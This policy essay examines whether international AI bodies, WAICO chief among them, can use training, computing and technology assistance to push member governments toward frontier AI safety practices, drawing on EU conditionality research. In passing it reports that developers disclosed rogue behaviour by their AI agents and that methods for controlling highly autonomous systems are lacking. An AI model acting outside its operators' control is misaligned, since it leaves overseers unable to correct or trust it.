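# How far international AI cooperation bodies can influence their members' safety practices

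## The bodies, their members and the safety practices in question

Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) through a small set of international forums, networks, organisations and treaties, most of them less than three years old. Some of these bodies only host discussion. Others test AI models, write guidance, or offer their members training, technology and access to computing power. A government that wants this help may accept conditions in return, and those conditions could concern safety. A body has leverage when it can change what a government does by giving, withholding or withdrawing something the government values.

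*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) surveys the functions that international bodies might perform. It suggests, speculatively, that access to advanced AI could draw states into a regime of common rules. It argues for international rules because AI products, accidents and misuse cross borders, so one state's regulation may fail to protect even its own population.

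### Frontier systems and how countries get them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some definitions also require that the systems be potentially dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024), for example, limits the term to highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The first definition has the advantage that a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model for danger.

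Developers build these systems with compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or "weights", and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Countries without a frontier developer therefore get AI in one of two forms. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone may download and run it without further consent. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the file on servers it controls, and users send requests over a network.

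A provider or its government can switch off a hosted model. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, the United States applied export controls on 12 June 2026 to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, and the company said it had to restrict access for foreign nationals. No government could have cut off foreign users who had already downloaded an open-weight model. But control over safety is also lost with such a model, because users who run it themselves can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it.

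### The main safety practices

Frontier safety practices are what developers and regulators do about severe risks from these systems, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or an AI system that acts outside its operators' control. The main ones on the developer's side are these:

- Dangerous-capability tests. Evaluators set the model a harmful task, for instance breaking into a protected computer network, and record how far it gets.
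- Release thresholds. The developer decides in advance which test result will hold a model back. It might rule that a model able to complete such a break-in without human help stays off the market until added safeguards block those requests.
- Protection of model weights. The developer guards the file against theft, for example by letting only a few employees copy it and logging each time they do.
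- Containment during development. In October 2026 about 400 scientists proposed that developers should at first keep frontier models "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks, as Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) relates.
- Outside audits. Someone other than the developer checks the model or the developer's procedures. New York state has opened a research centre at Binghamton with a remit to test frontier systems independently, according to Daws (2026), in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*.
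- Monitoring after release. A provider of a hosted model might watch for accounts that repeatedly ask for malicious code, and close them.
- Incident reports. The developer tells a regulator or the public when something has gone wrong, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026 when they disclosed rogue behaviour by their AI agents.

It is far from clear how well these practices work. In its first report, a scientific panel that the United Nations set up to assess AI found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel also counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide and observed that hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). An international body that persuaded every member to adopt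 all of these practices would spread the best methods now available but would not guarantee safety.

### What a developer does and what a state requires

Developers test models before release, and governments can require those tests by law. The members of an international body are, with few exceptions, governments, so the body can change what developers do only through government action. It can ask, help or press a government, which can then legislate, fund a testing institute or bargain with companies. Companies may attend the meetings, but they take on no duties of membership.

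The last step is weak in Britain, which has one of the best-known state testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, but no major AI developer. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute gets access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2026 the institute disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. By October the institute was evaluating the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister responsible said he was confident the access would continue, but conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology should be realistic about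 how permanent any arrangement is.

States that do have authority over developers use it to different degrees. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds companies that place AI systems on the European market, wherever they are headquartered. In the United States, six firms (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to voluntary safety measures but has no formal enforcement mechanism. The scientists' October letter argued that such voluntary commitments fall short.

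Technical standards fall between the two levels. Fort notes that international standards are mostly voluntary but can become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. The same standard can therefore be binding on developers in one member state and voluntary in another, and the body that wrote it has little say in where it becomes binding.

A legal duty to test also achieves little if nobody in the regulator's office can judge the results. The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Capacity-building (training, advice and institutional support that enable a government to do something it could not do before) is therefore directly connected to safety, even when it comes with no conditions.

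### The bodies in late 2026

The most useful way to sort the existing bodies is by what they control, since a body can only withhold what it has.

Forums control an agenda and a set of published findings. The United Nations runs two, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue is open to all UN member states, and governments discuss approaches there with companies, academics and civil society also taking part. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve three-year terms independently of any government or company. The evidence for the Dialogue's first meeting came from the Panel's *Preliminary Report*, which warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory,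 as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes. Any influence it has must therefore come from people believing its findings. Tony Oweke, who formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance credibility among scientists with legitimacy among governments.

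The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an older forum of mostly wealthy market economies, and the Global Partnership on AI now works within it. Ho and colleagues classed the OECD's AI Principles, its policy observatory and the Partnership's expert reports as early efforts to build consensus. The Principles are a recommendation, so members are not legally bound to follow them.

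Testing networks control expertise. The main one is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links AI safety institutes and similar state-backed technical bodies. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British institute, AISI. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, an advisory guide for third-party evaluators on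 matters such as choosing benchmarks and drawing out a model's full abilities. The American member, a centre within the standards agency NIST, will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026).

A third kind of body promises development help. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe and ethical AI. China, which initiated and hosts the organisation, has pledged training places for developing countries.

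WAICO was still taking shape at the end of the year. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry said that the organisation had 38 founding members, that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, and that the organisation still had to be brought into operation (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). A Russian news item, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect. But a Russian government resolution accepting the agreement took effect the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia's approval.

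Treaties legally bind their parties once they are in force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which overlaps only partly with the severe risks described above. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the delay. Until then, a signatory's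 main duty is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties would interpret the text and follow its implementation, but it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

The European Union, the only party to have ratified the convention, declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. Portfolio gives this as the reason the EU moved early. Because the EU already had detailed legislation in place, its ratification is weak evidence that the treaty can change anyone's practice.

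None of these bodies controls the flow of advanced chips or access to the leading hosted models. When Ho and colleagues mapped existing international efforts in 2023, the only one they listed under control of inputs was semiconductor export controls, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each impose individually. A single state likewise imposed the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models.

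### Where the frontier developers are

Very few countries have a frontier developer. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the Global Dialogue, said in an interview carried by allAfrica that these developers "are basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China. Hardware is concentrated in the same two countries. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

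Membership of the bodies tends to follow the same division. The United States belongs to the OECD and the testing network and has signed the Council of Europe convention. China has done none of these and leads WAICO, which the United States has not joined. Only the UN's forums include both countries. A few smaller states have ties to both sides. Georgia has signed both the convention and the WAICO agreement, and Kenya, a member of the testing network, is listed among WAICO's first signatories in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*.

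Any plan to trade assistance for safer practices depends on whether the states that need help include those whose practices matter most. In WAICO's case they appear not to. China is the only member with notable AI capabilities, according to The Indian Express, and it is the one offering the help. Conditions on aid bind only the recipients. Laos or Zambia could accept a rule requiring them to test frontier models before release without giving anything up, but the rule would not change practices at any laboratory now working at the frontier.

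The recipients' practices still matter. A state without a developer can decide which models its ministries buy, what security it demands of data centres on its territory, and whether it investigates people who misuse an open-weight model. These choices may matter more over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate held, a model that only a handful of companies can afford to train today would cost a hundredth as much in four years, and some of the countries now asking for training courses could have developers able to build it.

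## How assistance becomes leverage

Receiving training or computing power gives a government a reason to change its safety practices only if the help depends on those practices. Political scientists call this conditionality. Much of their research on it concerns the enlargement of the European Union, where countries had to adopt the Union's laws and democratic standards before they could join.

### The external incentives model

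*Governance by conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) presented the external incentives model, using case studies from many policy areas in Central and Eastern Europe. The model treats enlargement as a bargain. The EU offers a reward for meeting a condition, and the candidate's government accepts if it would gain more from the reward than it would lose by meeting the condition. If the government refuses, the EU usually withholds the reward and does nothing more. *Costs, Commitments, and Compliance*, a comparison of Belarus, Slovakia, Turkey and Latvia, calls this strategy "reinforcement by reward".

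Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, restated the model and compared it with later events. The bargain's success depends first on the reward. Material rewards work better than praise, large rewards better than small, and near rewards better than distant.

The condition also has to be clear, because a government that does not know exactly what it must do tends to delay, do too little or do the wrong thing. A condition that names the tests and sets a deadline is clearer to a ministry than "test advanced models adequately". But Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that detailed rules create loopholes, as the American tax code does, and that governments often design an activity to fit the letter of a rule. For example, world trade rules forbade the United States to impose quotas on Japanese steel, so American trade lawyers invented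 an arrangement under which the Japanese producers limited their own sales "voluntarily".

For conditional assistance to be credible, the recipient must believe that it will get the reward if it meets the conditions and lose it if it doesn't. These two requirements can conflict. A provider that hardly needs the recipient can easily walk away, so the recipient will believe its threat to withhold the reward but has reason to doubt its promise to deliver it.

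The last element is the cost of adoption to the government in office. Romania's government broke the rule of law to impeach an unpopular president who was unlikely to win re-election anyway, and it generally gave way when the EU objected. The governments of Hungary and Poland depended much more on breaches of the rule of law to hold power, and the EU had far less influence on them. Buscaneanu and Li (2024), in *The External Incentives Model Embedded*, separate the cost of domestic transformation from the cost of regulation when they apply the model to five eastern neighbours of the EU. Some governments even welcome an outside condition because it helps them push through a reform they already wanted.

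### A rule for when recipients comply

One inequality can hold most of this logic. It is a simplification for the purpose of illustration and does not come from Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier. A recipient complies when

p × (B − A) > C

B is the value of the benefit still at stake. A is the outside option, the best substitute the recipient can get elsewhere. C is what the recipient loses by complying, and p is how much non-compliance raises the chance of losing the benefit.

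Suppose a provider cuts off half of the recipients that break its condition and, because of budget cuts or political quarrels, a tenth of those that keep it. Breaking the condition then raises the chance of losing the benefit from 10% to 50%, so p is 0.4. A recipient that loses the benefit falls back on its substitute, so its loss is only B − A. The left side of the inequality is the expected loss from non-compliance, which the recipient compares with the cost of compliance.

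Suppose a government receives computing time and training worth 100 units on condition that it sets up an office to test AI models before its ministries buy them. The office costs 25 units.

| Situation | B | A | p | C | p × (B − A) | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, nothing delivered yet | 100 | 0 | 0.4 | 25 | 40 | Yes |
| A rival offers a substitute worth 60 | 100 | 60 | 0.4 | 25 | 16 | No |
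| The provider has delivered 70 and cannot take it back | 30 | 0 | 0.4 | 25 | 12 | No |
| The provider seldom carries out its threat | 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 25 | 20 | No |

The provider could try to compensate for a rival by being stricter, but it would need a p above 0.625. After delivering 70, it would need a p above 0.83, which means cutting off nearly every violator while almost never letting down a recipient that complied. Training is the clearest example of a benefit that nobody can take back, because officials keep what they learned. Whether the provider can take back chips and models depends on how it supplies them.

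The EU had unusually strong leverage over countries seeking membership because no rival could offer them anything comparable. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, the EU accounted for almost 75% of the Western Balkans' trade in 2016, against 5.5% for China and 4.7% for Russia. A state that wants AI infrastructure is probably in a stronger bargaining position, because the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power compete with each other.

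The value of p can also collapse when a state doubts that it will get the promised reward even if it complies. After the EU opened membership talks with Turkey in 2005, Austria and France announced that they would hold referendums on its accession, and surveys until 2010 found that most EU citizens opposed it whether or not Turkey met the conditions. Turkey could expect to stay outside even if it complied, and its early democratic progress turned into decline. Macedonia met enough conditions for the European Commission to recommend opening talks repeatedly, but Greece vetoed them because of a dispute over the country's name, and Macedonia's reforms slowed too. A body in which every member can veto a reward will have the same trouble making credible promises.

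The inequality leaves out timing and treats compliance as all or nothing. Recipients can also pretend to comply by passing a law and ignoring it, or by accepting money for one purpose and moving their own money from that purpose to another. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) list four constraints on aid donors: such evasion, weak threats, competition among donors, and the cost of monitoring. Competition raises A, and the other three lower p.

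### Why threats to withdraw help are often empty

The value of p depends on what the provider would do if a recipient broke the condition, and cutting off help usually hurts the provider too. The best-known version of this problem is the Samaritan's dilemma. A donor that gives aid because it cares about poor people would harm those people by stopping. The recipient's government knows this and expects the aid to continue whatever it does, so the donor's threat to stop is weaker the more it cares.

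The economist Jakob Svensson argues in *When is foreign aid policy credible* that if aid goes where need is greatest, a government that reduces poverty can expect less of it, and so has little incentive to help its poor. An AI body that gave the most help to the members with the weakest regulators would similarly reduce their incentive to improve those regulators, though probably by less, since governments have other reasons to want competent regulators.

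Less generous motives can have the same effect. A lender may keep paying because it fears that the recipient will otherwise stop repaying its old loans. Berlinschi (2014) reports this explanation from the literature on why the World Bank almost never cancels a programme. A state that offers AI models abroad to win customers or allies would likewise risk losing them if it withdrew the models.

The way aid agencies work weakens the threat further. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, argues that voters in the donor country cannot see what aid achieves, so politicians and managers focus on how much the agency spends. Agencies also tend to commit money to a country before deciding whether to pay it out. By then the money has no other use, and withholding it looks like a failure to deliver. Many country departments of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, made as much as 40%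 of the year's payments in the last two months of the budget cycle. Consistent with this argument, the share of committed money that donors paid out in 200 adjustment programmes had no relation to whether the recipient carried out the agreed reforms.

An AI body that measured its success by the number of officials trained or computing hours delivered would be under the same pressure. Svensson proposes committing one sum to a group of recipients and dividing it afterwards according to their relative performance. If one country does not reform, the donor can then give the money to the others. Computing time would suit this scheme well, because hours that one member forfeits can go to another. But the body would have to rank its members, and governments that join as equals may not agree to that.

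### Prior and continuing conditions

A provider can require compliance before it delivers a benefit (a prior condition) or for as long as the recipient keeps the benefit (a continuing condition). Prior conditions are easier to enforce because the provider only has to withhold help that nobody depends on yet, whereas withdrawing existing help could leave a research project without servers. But once the provider has permanently handed over everything, it has nothing left to withhold (B is zero), and the recipient can go back on what it promised.

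EU accession is a good test because a candidate meets most of the conditions before it receives a membership that the EU cannot easily take away. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier expected compliance to deteriorate after the eastern enlargement, and compliance with democratic standards did deteriorate in some countries. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and in Poland from 2015 concentrated power, and the EU had not managed to reverse this by 2017. It could in theory suspend some of a member's rights, but only if all the other member governments agreed that a serious breach had occurred.

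The prediction failed for the rules of the single market. Between 2008 and 2015, most of the new members had better records than most of the old ones, with Poland the main exception. Part of the reason may be that members still face a credible penalty, since the European Commission can take them to court over these rules and the court can fine them. But the fines are far smaller than the loss of membership would have been, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier admit that such a strong record is puzzling under their model. The continuing benefits of membership may also help. *Do Membership Benefits Buy Regulatory Compliance?*, a statistical study of 15 member states from 1978 to 1999, found qualified support for the claim that states that benefit more also comply better.

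Providers can combine the two kinds of condition by delivering assistance in instalments. The EU made opening membership talks with Croatia conditional on the arrest of a general wanted for war crimes by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and Croatia cooperated with the tribunal. In 2011 the EU told Serbia that it could not advance toward membership without a constructive dialogue with Kosovo. Serbia complied, and the Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status. Each step was a prior condition for the next reward, and much of the benefit was still to come. In the worked example, the provider keeps its leverage as long as at least 62.5 of the original 100 remains undelivered. Once less than that remains, it needs to offer a new benefit or one that the recipient must renew, such as a yearly allocation of computing time.

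Frontier safety practices call for continuing conditions more than most reforms do. A government can abolish a tariff once, but a developer has to repeat its dangerous-capability tests for every new model, and a regulator has to keep checking them. A law passed to qualify for assistance is therefore little guide to what will happen two or three models later. The body has to rely on continuing conditions, which providers find the hardest kind to enforce.

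### Help without threats

All of this assumes that states break rules because breaking them pays, which Chayes and Chayes think is seldom the case. No state has to sign a treaty that harms it, and long negotiations give each one a chance to fit the text to its interests. Once a state has signed, its officials follow the treaty by routine, as they do other rules, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade the rest. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations in which the political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases where the United States seriously considered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment.

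On this account, states usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, because the required changes take time, or because they lack the capacity to do what they promised. How much capacity matters depends on whose behaviour the rule is meant to change. Even a poor state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes a law, detailed regulations, technical judgement and money. Rules on frontier AI resemble the sulphur treaties because they are meant to change what private developers do.

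If that is right, assistance can work without a threat, because training lowers C, the cost of complying. If training cuts the cost of the testing office from 25 to 10, the recipient complies in every row of the table, including those where the rival makes its offer (16 > 10) and where the provider has already delivered 70 (12 > 10). It then doesn't matter that the provider cannot take the training back. Withdrawing help from a member that had failed for lack of skilled staff would only make another failure more likely.

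This account is plausible for AI because the UN panel found that most countries cannot assess the most capable models. Evidence from the EU also gives it some support. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that new members that had built specialised offices for applying EU law before joining performed better afterwards, even though their public administrations were generally less efficient than those of the old members.

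Conditions may also do damage when a government was already willing to act. *On the Conditional Success of International Conditionality Policies* argues that outside incentives can gradually displace that government's own motivation. Its evidence comes from Greece and Spain during the eurozone crisis, when the conditions were exceptionally harsh, so it is hard to know how far the effect would extend to a training programme with a few safety requirements attached.

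### Whether high compliance proves anything

Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance with treaties, and they call their belief in states' willingness to comply a background assumption. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) go further in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepting that compliance is generally high and punishment rare, but they deny that punishment is therefore unnecessary.

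Downs and colleagues compare treaties to school concerts. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She finds equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they agree to, and they will rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect everyone to break. Interpreting a compliance rate therefore requires knowing the treaty's "depth of cooperation", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

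They illustrate the connection with a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complies, and this temptation grows faster than the shared benefit as the cuts get deeper. The only penalty for cheating is that the other side suspends the agreement. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if the suspension lasts two periods, but no cut deeper than about 37% holds even if the suspension is permanent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper agreements need stronger penalties wherever a state can profit by cheating.

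The historical evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The second round of strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union led to an agreement that allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, so complying took little sacrifice. When world trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators more automatic. The naval treaty of the 1920s set demanding limits but had weak enforcement. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. A lack of capacity does not explain these excesses, since the shipyards were able to build such ships.

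Several arms agreements from the end of the Cold War are also awkward for Downs and colleagues, because they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. The researchers reply that the Soviet system was collapsing and would not have kept its old arsenal anyway. That is reasonable, but it also shows how much their argument depends on guessing what a state would have done without the treaty.

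For an AI body, the disagreement is largely about what C consists of. If a regulator doesn't test models because none of its staff know how, training is the right response. But a government may also hold back because strict tests would delay a national developer while a foreign competitor releases its product. Training doesn't remove that disadvantage, and here Downs and colleagues are more convincing. The body can learn which problem it faces by giving the help first. If a regulator with trained staff and a budget still doesn't act, the obstacle is probably political.

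### Persuasion and professional habit

Officials can also change their minds about what they ought to do. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call this social learning, in which a government adopts a rule because it finds the rule legitimate and respects the organisation behind it. The organisation influences the government without leverage, because it withholds nothing.

Assistance becomes leverage largely through people who meet repeatedly. Chayes and Chayes describe treaty-making as a process in which governments sometimes discover what their interests are. They cite the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who observed that for most of the first decade of meetings under the postwar trade agreement, the delegates were largely the people who had drafted its rules. These delegates would have taken the agreement's collapse as a personal failure, and they were embarrassed when their own governments broke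 it. Testers of AI models who write a common guide together and meet every few months could develop a similar loyalty, though it would take years and would bind them more than their ministers.

In the EU's eastern enlargement, social learning mattered mostly where there was no offer of membership. New members have complied well with single-market rules. Habits their officials acquired before accession could explain this, but so could fines and administrative capacity, equally well. Turkey is a clearer example of social learning. When the prospect of membership faded after 2005, reforms continued in a few policy areas, partly because Turkish officials in networks with European colleagues kept adopting EU practices. From 2010, however, the dominant trend in Turkey was away from EU practices.

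## What the World AI Cooperation Organization can offer and require

WAICO promises its members training, technology and partners for projects. It could use this help as leverage by attaching conditions to it, but its founding agreement would need to allow that, and WAICO would need to control the help directly instead of relying on China to supply it.

### From a Chinese proposal to 38 members

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a summary by a European project that follows standards policy in China, traces WAICO to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. That declaration called for respect for national sovereignty and treated AI as a global public good. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025)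 reported. The foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said at the time that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

The 29 countries that signed the agreement a year later included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Dominica signed on 30 July 2026, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC lists 16 of these 37 countries in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. China's count had reached 38 by November. No country from the G7 or the European Union signed in July, according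 to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that a Chinese official said privately that Beijing plans to expand the organisation's membership vastly, mostly in the Global South. China has also approached the EU, according to Zerkalo's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. In November, China's ambassador in Washington called on the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Neither looks likely to accept soon, since both belong to Pax Silica, a rival US-led grouping on AI supply chains.

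WAICO has little to show yet apart from its membership. In August SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, and no budget, head or first project appears to have become public since. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" in Beijing, where Iran proposed a WAICO department for AI ethics and says it received some support. But the article gives two different dates for Iran's joining, and the event may have been a preparatory meeting rather than a session of WAICO's governing Council.

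### What the founding agreement contains

Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement's main articles. Article 2 sets four aims:

- human-centred AI that is available to all;
- wider cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment";
- a narrower gap between countries in access to AI;
- a collective response to AI's risks that promotes safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

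Safety is therefore one of WAICO's purposes, but it is much less prominent in the functions listed in Article 3. WAICO is supposed to match members that need technology with members that can supply it, and to build capacity. It should coordinate members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and encourage joint research and open-source work. It should also promote global AI governance in step with the UN and cooperate with other international organisations. The list does not include testing models, collecting incident reports or checking what members do. Article 3 also restricts WAICO to civilian AI, so a dangerous system built by a member's armed forces would be outside its remit.

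The agreement creates two organs, a Council of member states that makes the decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its yearly plenary session. It can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and it can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum. It tries to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum is 26. If only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision, while at a full meeting 13 opponents could block one. (Magliveras puts the smallest winning vote among the original 29 members at 13, but two-thirds of a 20-member quorum is 13.3, so it takes 14.) He mentions no veto or extra votes for China, which founded the organisation. If China has neither,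 the other members can outvote it.

The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start work with three members, a quorum of two, and decisions that need a single vote in favour. A single vote is unlikely to carry a decision, because decisions require a two-thirds majority. It would be enough only if the other member present abstained and the rules did not count an abstention as a vote. China has ratified the agreement and Russia has accepted it, so WAICO could begin soon, perhaps after one more state joins.

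WAICO has several sources of money under Article 9. Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes of contributor and an extra one for the least developed countries. Governments, international organisations, companies and individuals can also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort or restrict WAICO's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services.

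These rules leave a donor that cares about safety some room to set conditions. A government could offer to pay for a shared testing laboratory on condition that the members using it publish their results. Since safe AI is already one of WAICO's aims, the offer would not obviously distort its purposes. But WAICO's power to earn fees makes such conditions less attractive, because an organisation that depends partly on fees loses income whenever it excludes a customer.

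Membership is open to all states. The Council must approve applications, but Magliveras finds no entry criteria in Article 10. A member may leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay any contributions it owes.

### Whether WAICO could impose a safety condition

The Council could adopt a guideline that every member should test advanced models before its ministries use them, but it probably could not make the guideline binding. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO might produce "hard law" in the form of binding principles without a new treaty, but cites no article that would oblige a member to change its domestic law after voting against a guideline. An international organisation generally has only the powers that its founding treaty gives it, expressly or by implication, and Article 3 uses weak verbs to (for example) "align and coordinate" rules, "build policy consensus"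 and "share best practices". The Council can presumably settle WAICO's own affairs, such as its budget, by a two-thirds vote. The members could still write a separate treaty on testing, but it would bind only those that joined.

Magliveras also doesn't mention any power to inspect a member's laboratories or to suspend a member that breaks a rule. His commentary doesn't cover every article (it omits 4, 8, 11 to 14 and 16, among others), so a suspension clause could exist. But it would be odd for him to leave it out, because much of his commentary is about how the organisation might go wrong. The summary of the agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, doesn't mention suspension either. It describes an independent organisation that works by "extensive consultation,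 joint contribution and shared benefits".

Although WAICO cannot suspend members, it can probably still withhold particular benefits by deciding who takes part in a given project. For instance, the Council could set up a working group to share computing time and admit only members that have an office able to test models. A member without such an office would keep its seat and vote but would not get the computing time. It might have grounds to object under the aim of a "non-discriminatory environment", but a rule that applies to every member alike is hard to call discriminatory, especially if WAICO also helps members set up the office.

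Such a rule would face greater political obstacles than legal ones. Most members would be recipients of the computing time, and only 13 of them would be needed to block a condition. They might accept one if a donor required it for the whole programme, since refusing would leave them with no computing time. They would have little reason to accept it if they could have the programme without conditions.

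WAICO has also passed up conditions for joining, the kind of prior condition that worked best for the EU. At least 37 states signed the WAICO agreement without having to change their AI policies. The Council has to approve later applicants, so it could ask more of them, but it would then be demanding changes that the founders never had to make. This would also discourage the applicants that China is now courting.

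### China's pledges and WAICO's own resources

On 17 July 2026, the day after the signing, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced three kinds of help. China would provide 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. It would set up AI cooperation centres with BRICS, ASEAN, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the Arab League, the African Union and the Latin American bloc CELAC. It would also give 30 countries access to an AI-based early-warning system for severe weather, which BRICS Africa Channel calls MAZU.

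These are Chinese national pledges, not WAICO programmes, although Xi announced them at WAICO's launch. China decides who gets a place or a forecast, and WAICO's Council has no evident say.

| Benefit | Who controls it | Could WAICO withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seat and vote on the Council | WAICO | Probably not, without a suspension clause |
| Part in a future WAICO project | WAICO's Council | Yes, by setting entry criteria |
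| Introduction to a supplier of technology | WAICO runs the platform, the supplier owns the technology | Yes, but the two sides could deal directly |
| The 5,000 training places | China | No |
| Regional cooperation centres | China and its partner groupings | No |
| Weather-warning system | China | No |

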